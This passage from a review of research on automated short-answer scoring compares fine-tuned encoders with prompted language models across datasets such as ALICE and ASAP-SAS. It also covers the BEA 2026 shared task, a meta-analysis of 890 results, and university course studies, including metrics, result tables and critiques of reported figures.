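Fine-tuned encoders did best on these collections for several years after BERT's release, and the first large language models did not outperform them. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) reviews several comparisons. In Kortemeyer's 2024 test on science answers, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a larger related model, beat GPT-4. Chamieh, Zesch and Giebermann (2024) also found that fine-tuned models generally did better, especially on questions that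 required complicated reasoning or specialist knowledge. Ferreira Mello and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned BERT models beat GPT-4o prompted with a few marked examples, both on computer science answers in English and on biology answers in Portuguese.

GPT-4's results also varied widely between questions. Jiang and Bosch (2024), whose work Seuti and Ray Choudhury summarise, found QWKs from 0.45 to 0.82 across ASAP-SAS questions. Putting marked examples in the prompt helped more than asking the model to reason in steps, by about 0.08.

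Kortemeyer found, oddly, that GPT-4 became slightly more accurate when the prompt left out the reference answer. Seuti and Ray Choudhury suggest that it relied on knowledge from its training instead. Its training data may have included the test itself, which outsiders can't check for a commercial model. Such exposure would tend to raise a model's score, so it probably doesn't explain why GPT-4 scored lower than the encoders, but it is a good reason to distrust very high scores on old collections.

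ALICE mostly avoids this problem for now. GPT-5-mini, the most capable model that Sun and colleagues prompted, came out in 2025, before the organisers of a 2026 contest released the first public part of ALICE. Models trained later may have seen the data, which are now online.

### Macro-F1

Sun and colleagues report their main results as macro-F1. For each level of the rubric, the F1 score compares the answers that the marker put there with those that the grader put there:

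$$F1_j = \frac{2\,n_{jj}}{m_j + g_j} \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} F1_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of answers the marker put at level *j*, $g_j$ is the number the grader put there, $n_{jj}$ is the number both put there, and *K* is the number of levels. F1 falls if the grader misses answers that belong at a level or puts others there by mistake.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, Grader A gave 36 zeros and the teacher gave 40. Both gave zero to the same 32 answers, so F1 for level 0 is (2 × 32)/(36 + 40) = 0.84. F1 is 0.76 for level 1 and 0.80 for level 2. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three, 0.80. A rare level therefore counts as much as a common one, and a grader can't get a high score by ignoring it.

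Macro-F1 ignores the size of an error. Grader B, which gave full marks to ten worthless answers and no marks to ten perfect ones, has a macro-F1 of 0.75, close to Grader A's 0.80, although B's QWK is 0.29 and A's is 0.82. Sun and colleagues multiply macro-F1 by 100, and the rest of this account does the same. On this scale, guessing at random among three equally common levels would score about 33.

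### Results on ALICE

In ALICE, experts scored answers for concepts and skills as well as overall performance. In one physics question, students have to state two patterns in how a solar cell's output depends on its alignment. For overall performance, answers that cover both the angle of the light and the lit area get level 2, those that cover only one get level 1, and the rest get level 0. Separate rubrics cover whether the student used concepts such as energy conversion correctly and whether they reasoned from the experimental results. Overall performance correlates with the concept scores at 0.79 and with the skill scores at 0.63, so a student who gets the answer wrong may still show some command of the concepts.

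Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two BERT-type encoders and four small versions of Llama. They trained each model separately with rubric matching, which scores the answer against each rubric level as in the washing example, and with fixed labels, where the model receives the answer and a sample solution. They ran both methods with and without further context, making 24 combinations. They also prompted five language models without giving them any marked answers, but tested these only on the 22 unseen questions.

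| Grader | Unseen answers | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rubric matching, with question and solution | 76.7 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fixed labels | 76.2 | 66.4 |
| mmBERT (a BERT-type encoder), fixed labels | 72.1 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted with rubric, question and solution | – | 66.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted with rubric | – | 64.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted with level names only | – | 43.3 |

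Macro-F1 for overall performance, by Sun and colleagues' measurements.

All 24 fine-tuned combinations scored 5 to 12 points lower on unseen questions than on unseen answers. The average loss was about 8 points for rubric matching and 10 for fixed labels. One would expect rubric matching to lose less, because the grader is trained to decide whether an answer fits a description, and a new question comes with new descriptions. A fixed-label grader learns what good answers to particular questions look like, and much of that is useless for a new question.

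Some of the loss may be due to which questions were held out. There were only 22, two of them in physics, so a few difficult ones could move the average noticeably. The mix of subjects also differs, with mathematics making up 16% of the answers in the unseen-questions test but 6% in the unseen-answers test. On the other hand, a grader could lose more than 8 points when it moves to another school. The held-out questions come from the same project as the training questions and have rubrics in the same style, which might not be true of a new teacher's questions.

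Fine-tuning has only a small advantage over prompting on unseen questions. The best fine-tuned grader leads GPT-5-mini by 3.4 points, but this lead is inflated because that grader was picked as the best of 24 on the same answers used for the comparison. GPT-5-mini beat 20 of the 24, although it is one of its maker's smaller models and had no marked examples to learn from. Sun and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with rubric matching is the most reliable method. Their results support this for skills, where the best fine-tuned grader scored 65.4 and the best prompted one 60.3, but the two were nearly level for concepts, at 60.0 and 59.9. A teacher with a new question and no marked answers therefore loses little accuracy by prompting a capable model. A teacher who already has a hundred marked answers to the question has more reason to fine-tune, because marking new answers is easier for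 a grader that has been trained on the same question.

Fine-tuned graders can be small. The Llama model in the table has about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), few enough to run on a single ordinary graphics card. Schools that can't send students' work to an outside company could therefore run it themselves.

### What rubric text adds

Giving GPT-5-mini the full rubric instead of just the names of the levels raised its macro-F1 from 43.3 to 64.0. Adding the question and a sample solution raised it by only another two points. The full rubric also raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 36.0 to 60.2 and that of the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B from 42.0 to 60.6.

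The size of the gain makes sense because the label names don't specify what a correct answer must include. Without the rubric, a model choosing between "incorrect", "partially correct" and "correct" for the answer "The wind blows the damp air away" must guess whether the teacher also wants the student to mention that water evaporates faster into drier air.

The rubric did not help every model. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.7 without the rubric and 45.9 with it. On skills, the rubric lowered the score of Llama-3.3-70B from 34.4 to 25.5. A teacher who writes a careful rubric for a weak model may see no improvement, so the rubric is worth testing on a few marked answers.

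The same text also helped fine-tuned graders on new questions. On concepts, the fixed-label version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 41.0 on unseen questions when given the answer and sample solution, and 52.7 when Sun and colleagues added the question and rubric. Adding the question and sample solution raised the overall score of the rubric-matching version of this model from 62.6 to 69.5, but lowered that of XLM-RoBERTa-Long, an older type of encoder, from 62.2 to 55.8.

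### The BEA 2026 shared task

Before the full ALICE collection appeared, some of its makers ran a contest, or "shared task", on an earlier part of it at the 2026 BEA workshop on language technology in education. Teams had to apply written rubrics to German answers in science and mathematics (Gombert, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring*). The four tracks covered unseen answers and unseen questions, each scored on three levels and on two. The data contained 7,899 labelled answers to 78 questions, according to *When AI Grading Should Hold Back*, a blog post by Netresearch, a company whose researchers took part. Sun and colleagues list a published version with about 13,000 answers and 117 questions, so Netresearch's count probably leaves out the test answers.

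A team called IWM-DKM won all four tracks. It used LoRA to fine-tune several Qwen models, an open-weight family from China, and combined their outputs by voting. In the *Proceedings of the 21st Workshop on Innovative Use of NLP* (2026), team members Belcher, De Kuthy, Meurers and colleagues describe three additions to ordinary fine-tuning: model-generated background knowledge about the subject, written-out reasoning, and rubrics reworked as checklists or decision trees. A tree for the washing question might check whether the answer mentions the removal of humid air, then whether it mentions faster evaporation into drier air, and assign the level from the two results.

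Detmar Meurers, who leads the winning group, says in IWM's *AI grades student answers* (2026) that marking free text reliably requires specific methods, not just general AI applications. The rankings favour specialised systems, but the margins are narrow. The WSE Research team, which also fine-tuned Qwen models, came second on three tracks and third on the other. Netresearch puts its distance from first place at 0.006 to 0.017. In the team's own trial before the contest, its best fine-tuned model had a QWK of 0.769, against 0.748 for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest commercial model it prompted. A school may reasonably decide that a difference of 0.02 isn't worth the cost of fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model.

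Other entries make the comparison between fine-tuning and prompting less clear. In *ASLAN at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2*, Bexte, Ding and colleagues (2026) got their best results on unseen answers from graders that measure similarity between texts, which beat both their prompted language models and their conventional classifiers. Comparing an answer with a single reference answer has the weaknesses described earlier, but when many marked answers to the same question are available, a program can also find close matches for answers that are wrong or half right. For unseen questions, the team relied mainly on zero-shot prompting. The WSE Research team did well on familiar questions by combining several graders, but found that a single larger model worked better with new rubrics.

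Sastre, Remersaro and colleagues (2026), in *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2*, give official scores for three tracks:

| Track | QWK | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen answers, three levels | 0.729 | 6th of 8 |
| Unseen answers, two levels | 0.674 | 4th of 9 |
| Unseen questions, two levels | 0.49 | 4th of 8 |

QWK gives partial credit for near misses on a three-level scale, but with two levels every error has the same weight and QWK is identical to Cohen's kappa. The first two rows therefore do not show that three levels are easier to assign than two.

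The drop from 0.674 to 0.49 is also not quite what it seems, because the two scores belong to different methods. On unseen answers, Sastre and colleagues did best with "meta-prompting", in which a language model studies marked answers from the training data and writes a tailored grading prompt. On unseen questions, their best result came from a standard prompt for Gemini 3 Flash. The listings in Wizwand's *2-Way Classification on BEA Shared Task 2 Track 3 (Unseen Answers) 2026* (2026) and Wizwand's *2-Way Classification on BEA Shared Task 2 Track 4 (Unseen Questions) 2026* (2026) allow a comparison of like with like:

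| Method | Unseen answers | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-prompting | 0.674 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash, standard prompt | 0.598 | 0.49 |
| Support vector machine | 0.52 | 0.341 |

The support vector machine, an older kind of program that learned from counts of short text sequences, lost 0.18. Gemini 3 Flash lost 0.11 even though nobody had fine-tuned it on the familiar questions, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain all of its loss. The held-out questions may have been harder to mark, or their marks may have been less spread out, which lowers any form of kappa. Gemini's weighted F1 fell less sharply, from 83.5 to 78.9, which gives some support to the second explanation.

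Gombert and colleagues call generalisation to unseen questions a central challenge, and the scores support this. Half the teams on the unseen-questions track had a kappa of 0.49 or lower, well below the 0.70 that testing organisations ask for.

### Moving between collections

Grading a new question within one project is a fairly easy test. Seuti and Ray Choudhury ran a harder one, in which they gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout prompts containing five marked examples from one collection and had them grade answers from another.

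When Seuti and Ray Choudhury used ASAP-SAS examples to grade CSEE, a collection of English writing by Chinese secondary-school students, QWK was 9% lower for Gemini, 13% lower for GPT-4o mini and 17% lower for Llama than with examples from CSEE itself. CSEE contains letters and short compositions, so grading it is closer to marking essays than to checking an explanation of evaporation. Using examples from an essay collection to grade the short-response collections reduced QWK by the same 13% for GPT-4o mini, but by 47% for Llama and 76% for Gemini.

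One likely cause is that the borrowed examples use a different marking scale. Some essays in the source collection are marked out of 60, whereas ASAP-SAS answers get at most 3. But the effect also varied by model. Between two essay collections, borrowed examples improved Gemini's QWK by 9% and almost eliminated Llama's. A department can't predict from these results whether a prompt from another course will work, so it would need to test the prompt on its own marked answers.

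Absolute scores in S-GRADES were low. Across the short-answer collections with numerical marks, the average QWK was between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the model. For essays it was about 0.42 to 0.43. The Mohler answers were the hardest to grade, which Seuti and Ray Choudhury attribute to many of them being brief and vague. The prompts may also be partly responsible. Seuti and Ray Choudhury say the prompts contained general marking principles, sample reasoning or examples, the question and the answer. If they left out each question's own rubric, the ALICE results suggest that agreement would be poor. Some test sets are also very small, and one operating-systems collection has only three to eight test answers per question.

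S-GRADES keeps its copy of the test labels private, which stops competitors from tuning their graders to them. A grader may still have been exposed to the data earlier, because 11 of the 14 collections are publicly available elsewhere.

### Marks in the middle of the scale

An average over all answers can hide where a grader goes wrong. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) criticise both macro-F1 and kappa for this in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*. On ALICE, errors are concentrated at the intermediate levels, which Sun and colleagues found remained difficult for all their methods. Neighbouring rubric levels often overlap, so a partly correct answer can be mistaken for one a level above or below, whereas a blank or perfect answer has only one neighbouring level.

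That alone would make the middle harder for people as well. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues tested this on their own collection of Hebrew answers from Israeli secondary schools. One question asked how carbon monoxide from smoking impairs exercise, and the other asked how anaemia does. The rubric lists ten elements of a full explanation, each marked present or absent. A biology education expert marked 304 answers from 152 students, and those marks served as the reference.

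The researchers then compared a second expert, an encoder fine-tuned on 669 students' work, and three prompted models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each prompt covered a single rubric element and included ten marked examples. The prompted models graded every element three times, and the majority result was used. The table gives the average number of elements, out of ten, on which each grader or expert disagreed with the reference. The columns are for answers with 0, 6 or 10 elements present.

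| | Smoking: 0 | Smoking: 6 | Smoking: 10 | Anaemia: 0 | Anaemia: 6 | Anaemia: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 2.43 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 2.78 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.10 | 2.96 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 2.61 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.09 | 5.57 | 4.06 | 2.18 |

The GPT models were nearly perfect on complete answers, but misjudged two or three of the ten elements on answers that contained six. The second expert misjudged at most about half an element in these columns and was not clearly less accurate in the middle of the scale, so the models' errors there aren't entirely due to the answers being hard to mark. However, the two experts had trained together on the rubric and were unusually consistent. Two ordinary teachers might well disagree more about answers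 in the middle.

GPT-4o disagreed less with the reference when given more marked examples. With two examples per prompt, it differed on an average of 1.89 elements for smoking and 2.01 for anaemia. With ten, the averages fell to 1.40 and 1.38. The encoder, trained on hundreds of answers, averaged 0.79 and 0.88. Fine-tuning has its clearest advantage here, on partly correct answers to a question with many marked examples. An overall score understates that advantage if most students get everything right or everything wrong.

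These are errors in individual elements, not in total marks. A grader that misses one element and wrongly credits another makes two errors but gives the right total, so the table may exaggerate the harm to students' grades. It doesn't exaggerate the harm to feedback, because the student is told that a step they got right is missing and that one they left out is correct. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues add that students with partial understanding are often better able to benefit from feedback than weaker students. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, whose paper is also in the *Proceedings of the 21st Workshop on Innovative Use of NLP*, found a similar result for handwritten mathematics. They tested 11 models that process images and text, and all did worse on work by students who may need more help.

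Claude Opus 4.5 was the best prompted model on the smoking question, but on anaemia it credited answers that deserved nothing with more than five elements on average. The two questions share a rubric and call for nearly the same explanation, so a lack of biological knowledge is an unlikely cause. The prompts were originally designed for GPT-4o and may have suited Claude badly. They may also have lowered GPT-5.2's performance, which was no better overall than that of the older GPT-4o. This suggests that a newer model will not necessarily mark better with an old prompt. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all date from late 2025, and more capable models have come out since.

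## A pooled analysis of 890 results on school pupils' answers

The result of comparing a few models can change with the prompt or the set of questions. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate what they have in common. *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a meta-analysis of short-answer grading that Michael Hardy of Stanford University published in March 2026, covers studies that used the ten ASAP-SAS questions. Five of the questions are about science and five are about a passage the pupils had read.

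### How Hardy combined the studies

Searches of Google Scholar and four other databases found 205 different papers that mention the collection, 75 of which tested a pretrained language model on it. Hardy kept only studies that reported the QWK for all ten questions or released the data needed to calculate it, and left out combinations of models. The analysis included eight studies from 2019 to 2026. Each "result" is the QWK of one model, used in one way, on one question. A single study can supply many results, and one supplied 360, so the 890 results are much less evidence than 890 separate experiments would be.

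Hardy first converted every QWK with a formula known as Fisher's z:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\text{QWK}}{1-\text{QWK}}$$

QWK can't go above 1, so the values for good graders bunch together near the top, where random error is also smaller. This is a problem for regression, which assumes that a factor has the same effect everywhere on the scale and that the errors are equally spread. Fisher's z stretches the top of the scale, so an improvement from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes a rise of 0.14, and one from 0.85 to 0.95 a rise of 0.58.

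The regression is a mixed-effects model. In simplified form it is

$$z = \beta_1\,\text{reading} + \beta_2\,\text{GPT-style} + \beta_3\log(\text{size}) + \beta_4\,\text{marker agreement} + t + u + e$$

The first four terms represent question type, model type, model size and the QWK between human markers on the same question. The term *t* covers the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and the size of its vocabulary. The term *u* adjusts for each model, study and training method, separately for each question. These adjustments allow for a study whose results are all unusually low, or a model that does badly on only one question. Without them, the study with 360 results would dominate the estimates. The term *e* is the remaining error.

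### The main findings

Hardy fitted seven versions of this model. The table gives the estimates from the last one, which uses Bayesian methods because there are so few studies.

| Factor | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading question, compared with science | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.03 |
| GPT-style model, compared with encoder | −0.37 | −0.58 to −0.14 |
| Model size (logarithm) | +0.06 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
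| Agreement between markers | 0.00 | −0.27 to 0.28 |

The result for reading questions is the most solid, since it stays between −0.21 and −0.23 in all seven versions. One of these questions asked pupils to name a trait of a character called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. Human markers agreed almost perfectly (QWK 0.97), but the best model reached only 0.73 and GPT-4 0.50. Some pupils wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", which are a passing emotion and an action rather than traits. When Hardy repeated some of the studies' methods on a small scale, language models often missed this distinction. More detailed instructions, the full passage and a request to reason first made little difference, though Hardy describes this as anecdotal.

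Rose's question also illustrates the last row of the table, since it was easy for people to mark and hard for models. But the analysis has only ten questions, and so only ten values for agreement between markers. The interval is wide enough to allow a moderate link in either direction, so Hardy's failure to detect a link does not show that there is none.

### Reading the gap of 0.37

The abstract of *Autoscoring Anticlimax* reports that GPT-style models are 0.37 below encoders on average. This does not mean that a QWK of 0.78 becomes 0.41.

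Hardy ran the regression on the z scale, where the text gives the coefficient as −0.39. According to the methods section, values are converted back with tanh, the inverse of Fisher's z, which turns −0.39 into −0.37. The table apparently shows coefficients that Hardy converted one at a time in this way, since the printed intervals are symmetric only on the z scale. In one version of the model, for example, the estimate of −0.46 is well off the centre of its interval, −0.78 to 0.05. Converted to z, the estimate is −0.50, exactly midway between −1.05 and 0.05. A difference converted from z by itself is no longer a difference in QWK, so the coefficients in the table can't be read as one.

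The correct procedure is to convert the starting QWK to z, subtract 0.39 and convert the result back. The table's baseline for an encoder with the most common kind of tokenizer, on a science question, is 0.78, or 1.05 on the z scale. Subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.66, which converts to a QWK of about 0.58. The loss is 0.20, still enough to take a grader from above the usual threshold of 0.70 to well below it. The loss varies with the starting QWK, so 0.90 would fall to 0.79, and 0.50 to 0.16. The uncertainty is also large. At the two ends of the 95% interval, 0.78 would fall to 0.72 or to 0.37.

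The coefficient compares GPT-style models with encoders of equal size, but the data contain hardly any such pairs. The encoders typically have 0.1 to 0.2 billion parameters, and the GPT-style models have 8 billion or more. Hardy lists GPT-4 at about 1,800 billion, which must be an estimate because OpenAI has not published the number. If the regression uses the base-10 logarithm of size, as the paper's summary of the data does, GPT-4's larger size adds about 0.25 on the z scale relative to BERT, which would offset nearly two thirds of the penalty for being GPT-style.

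Hardy warns that readers should consider "only the direction (and not the magnitude)" of the coefficients. That is good advice, but a headline figure of 0.37 draws attention to magnitude. Even the direction is less certain for model type than for reading questions. The estimated effect of being GPT-style ranges from −0.14 to −0.46 across the seven versions, and the interval includes zero in four of them.

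Some of the data are doubtful too. In the largest study, the marks for one question looked as if they had been matched to the wrong answers, and some results from Todorov and colleagues were close to chance. Hardy describes excluding these results, but the 890 appear to include at least those for the mismatched question, because the largest study still has 60 results for each of its six models, or six full sets of ten questions.

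In an appendix, Hardy drops both studies, which removes 400 results, and fits nine more versions. The reading coefficient barely changes. The coefficient for GPT-style models shrinks to between −0.14 and −0.28, and its interval includes zero in eight of the nine versions. The benefit of size disappears or turns very slightly negative.

### Whether next-word training is to blame

GPT-style models, also called decoders, learn by predicting the next token from the tokens before it, while encoders such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Hardy argues that next-word training rewards fluent text and familiar wording, whereas markers must judge what a child meant, often despite odd spelling. On this view, poor agreement on short answers results from how the models were trained.

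If so, GPT-style models should lose more than encoders do when the question is about reading. Hardy's appendix includes a term for this difference, and it is about zero (0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.05), so both types lose about the same. AutoSAS, a 2019 program of neither type that used features such as word overlap and word embeddings, shows a similar drop. Its QWK averages 0.85 on the five science questions and 0.74 on the five reading questions, according to figures that Sun and colleagues collected for the ALICE paper. The difficulty seems to lie in the reading questions themselves, or in how programs of every kind have handled them.

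The studies also used the two types of model in different ways. Hardy's summary of the data gives these counts, with XLNet, a model that fits neither group neatly, counted as an encoder:

| | Fine-tuned | Prompted only |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 320 | 0 |
| GPT-style models | 80 | 490 |

No study prompted an encoder, and only two studies fine-tuned GPT-style models. The regression adjusts for training method, but it can't cleanly separate its effect from that of model type, because encoders were always fine-tuned and GPT-style models were nearly always prompted. Age also complicates the comparison, because the encoders are mostly from 2018 to 2021 and the GPT-style models from 2022 onwards.

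Fine-tuning could account for much of the gap without any difference in understanding, because a fine-tuned grader learns how strict the markers were, which a prompted one has to guess. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues cite two studies, one of Finnish undergraduates and one of introductory physics, in which GPT-4 marked more leniently than people did, which would lower its QWK.

A more direct test keeps the model and changes how it produces the mark. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, fine-tuned four GPT-style models on ASAP-SAS using two methods. In the first, the model wrote the mark as text. In the second, the model read the question, the answer and all the rubric levels in a single pass, and a small added layer scored each level from the model's internal vectors. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100, using the best of four variants of the second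 method.

| Model | Mark written as text | Mark from internal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.1 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.6 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6 | 79.4 |

Even the worst of the four variants beat the marks the models wrote, and this held for every model. All these models learned by predicting the next word, and this training evidently doesn't stop a model from holding the information a grader needs. Some of that information goes unused when the model has to write the mark, especially in the smallest model.

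GPT-style models used this way can also beat BERT-type encoders. They did so on ALICE, and Sun and colleagues report the same for the ten ASAP-SAS questions. There, a three-billion-parameter Llama model averaged a QWK of 0.79, compared with 0.755 for the best BERT-type model. But the Llama model is more than twenty times larger, so we can't tell from this comparison which type is better at equal size.

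The best evidence for that comes from outside grading. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, each an encoder and a GPT-style model, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters on the same data. The models in each pair differed only in their training task and the direction in which they processed text. The encoders were better at classification. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles matching an answer to a rubric, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and a GPT-style model with 400 million scored 88.2. Further training the GPT-style models to predict hidden words did not close the gap.

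This supports Hardy on the direction of the effect, though the difference is tiny compared with the one in the pooled data. In experiments with 38 models for *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) also found that training on hidden words generally worked better for classification. But for a fixed amount of computation, starting with next-word training and then switching to hidden words worked best. This is some evidence against the idea that next-word training teaches models habits that spoil their judgement of meaning.

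Next-word training may therefore reduce accuracy slightly, but most of the pooled gap probably has other causes, mainly that fine-tuned encoders were compared with prompted GPT-style models. Results also depend heavily on how the models are prompted. The study with 360 results and Jiang and Bosch's tests of GPT-4 both used prompting alone, but the median QWK was 0.45 in the first and 0.63 in the second.

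### Questions that studies leave out

Hardy also accuses other researchers of hiding poor results. Of the 75 papers that tested a language model on ASAP-SAS, 65 did not report QWK, did not cover all ten questions, or both, which Hardy considers no coincidence. The main evidence is that no paper that covered only some questions included those on which more complete studies had found low agreement. If researchers had chosen questions without regard to the results, some should have ended up with the hard ones.

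The pattern is suspicious, but outsiders can't check it because Hardy deliberately doesn't name the papers. Hardy also doesn't say how many dropped questions and how many merely used another measure. The counts are inconsistent too. Taking 65 from 75 leaves ten papers, but Hardy writes that nine met the criteria and then removes three, which should leave six, not eight.

Results for individual questions can also be missing for innocent reasons. *RubricWorld* (2026), a study of how to improve the rubrics that language models use for grading, reports only the first of the ten questions, explaining that all four marks are common enough there to test the boundaries between them. It makes no claim about the other nine. Sun and colleagues give one macro-F1 for the whole of ASAP-SAS in their main results because they use that measure for all six of their collections.

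The question in *RubricWorld* is a science question, and the three-billion-parameter Llama did better on it than on any other, with a QWK of 0.88. On the hardest question its QWK was 0.71. If papers tend to report questions like the first, whatever the reason, their published figures will make graders look better than a teacher with a mixture of questions should expect. Hardy's rule of accepting only complete sets protects the meta-analysis from this bias.

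### Older and newer models

The models in the pooled studies range from BERT to GPT-4.1 mini, which came out in 2025 and accounts for only 20 of the 890 results. Most of the prompted results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and other models of that period, such as PaLM 2 and Mistral Large. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about the models that a school would prompt at the end of 2026.

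Newer results weaken the case against prompting. On ALICE's unseen questions, GPT-5-mini came close to the best fine-tuned grader. But ALICE has no literature questions, so it can't show whether newer models match fine-tuned graders on questions like the one about Rose. Testing them on all ten ASAP-SAS questions would be easy, although a high score might partly reflect memorized training data.

The gap between science and reading has lasted longer. The three-billion-parameter Llama from the ALICE paper, a 2024 model fine-tuned on all ten questions, averages 0.84 on science and 0.74 on reading. AutoSAS had almost the same averages in 2019.

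## Short answers from real courses and examinations

Marking for a university course differs from marking a public collection of answers because the questions often require specialist knowledge, the rubric may be a few notes for colleagues who know the subject, and a single lecturer usually marks each answer. Studies of such courses tend to be smaller than benchmark tests, but they better reflect how automated marking would affect students. Most test prompted language models.

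### A severe grader in an intensive-care course

Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, had a language model mark 557 answers by 215 students on a postgraduate course about machines that help critically ill patients breathe. The students had written the answers for assessment between 2020 and 2024, and a human expert had marked them. The prompt used the course's own rubric unchanged. The paper calls the model GPT-4o but gives its identifier as gpt-4-turbo, which belongs to a slightly older model, and newer models have replaced both.

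Averaged over five runs, the model's scores were 1.34 marks out of 10 lower than the expert's. The limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, ran from 5.21 marks below the expert's score to 2.52 above it. The paper's text gives narrower limits, but only these fit its stated mean and standard deviation. For more than 60% of the answers, the two scores differed by more than one mark, the largest difference that Jade and Yartsev consider acceptable in a high-stakes examination.

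Severity explained only part of the disagreement. The ICC for absolute agreement was 0.20, and the ICC for consistency, which ignores severity, was only 0.27. Adding 1.34 to each of the model's marks would still have left them up to 3.9 marks too high or too low.

The published variances imply that the expert's marks had a standard deviation of about 0.9, compared with about 2.1 for the model's. The expert's narrow spread lowers both ICCs but does not affect the limits of agreement.

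### The right order but the wrong marks

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compares three models with instructors on 3,041 answers, on topics including software architecture, testing and Spring Boot (a set of tools for writing Java programs). All three models ranked the answers in much the same order as the instructors, with correlations from 0.785 to 0.815. But correlation doesn't reflect constant differences in marks, and on average DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 0.55 lower than the instructors, Gemini 0.06 higher and Qwen 1.28 higher.

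These constant errors do matter at a pass mark. Suppose that a test is marked out of 10 with a pass mark of 5, that the instructor's marks follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and that the models make no other errors, so they rank the students exactly as the instructor does. DeepSeek would fail everyone the instructor gave less than 5.55, including 10% of the class who should have passed. Qwen would pass everyone the instructor gave at least 3.72, including 18% of the class who should have failed.

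A teacher could measure the offset on a sample of answers and correct for it, but one correction may not suit every topic. DeepSeek marked answers on architecture 1.16 too low and answers on Spring Boot 0.32 too high. Adding 0.55 to all its marks would leave the architecture marks 0.61 too low and the Spring Boot marks 0.87 too high.

Unlike bias, errors that vary from answer to answer partly cancel when an examination adds up marks for many answers, provided the errors are independent. Gemini had almost no bias, but its marks still differed from the instructors' by 1.22 on average. Over ten answers, its typical error would grow to about 3.9 marks, while Qwen's bias alone would add 12.8.

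A dental examination in Cairo illustrates how much harm an unbiased grader can do at a pass mark. *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts* (Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek-3, both since superseded, with three trained markers on 2,358 answers by 262 students to nine questions on gum disease. The rubric gave up to three marks each for clarity, accuracy, completeness and language, so half the marks depended on expression.

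ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek-3 both averaged about 7.0 out of 12, close to the markers' 6.8. DeepSeek-3's intraclass correlation (ICC) with the markers was 0.87, slightly above the markers' 0.84 with each other. The answers ranged from very poor to excellent, which raises the ICC. But among answers the markers gave 4 to 7 marks, which is around the pass mark, ChatGPT-4 misclassified 51.5% and DeepSeek-3 misclassified 33.3%. Near a pass mark, answers differ little, and an error of one mark can change the result.

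The percentages are less precise than they look, because they match 17 and 11 answers out of 33. The paper's analysis probably rests on about 90 answers, with the counts scaled up to a total of 2,358. Its confidence intervals are about as wide as 90 answers would give, and every count in its table of classifications is, after rounding, a multiple of 26.2, which is 2,358 divided by 90.

### Physics questions, plots and essays

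*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on different kinds of physics work at Durham University. All five models were recent when tested but now have successors. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the marks, not their size. Each range covers the correlations for the individual models.

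| Work | Number | Without solution or guide | With solution or guide | Between markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 771 | 0.61 to 0.69 | – | – |
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.82 to 0.89 | – |
| Plots | 1,400 | – | 0.84 to 0.91 | about 0.8 |
| Essays | 55 sets of five | −0.01 to 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.05 | 0.05 |

The good results in the first two rows are for answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not students, wrote for an earlier study, partly because the university does not release students' scripts. Yeadon and colleagues advise treating these results as an upper limit on what the models would achieve with real students' answers. Each exam question also had only one marker, the person who set it. Three people marked each school and textbook question, and all three agreed on 77% of them.

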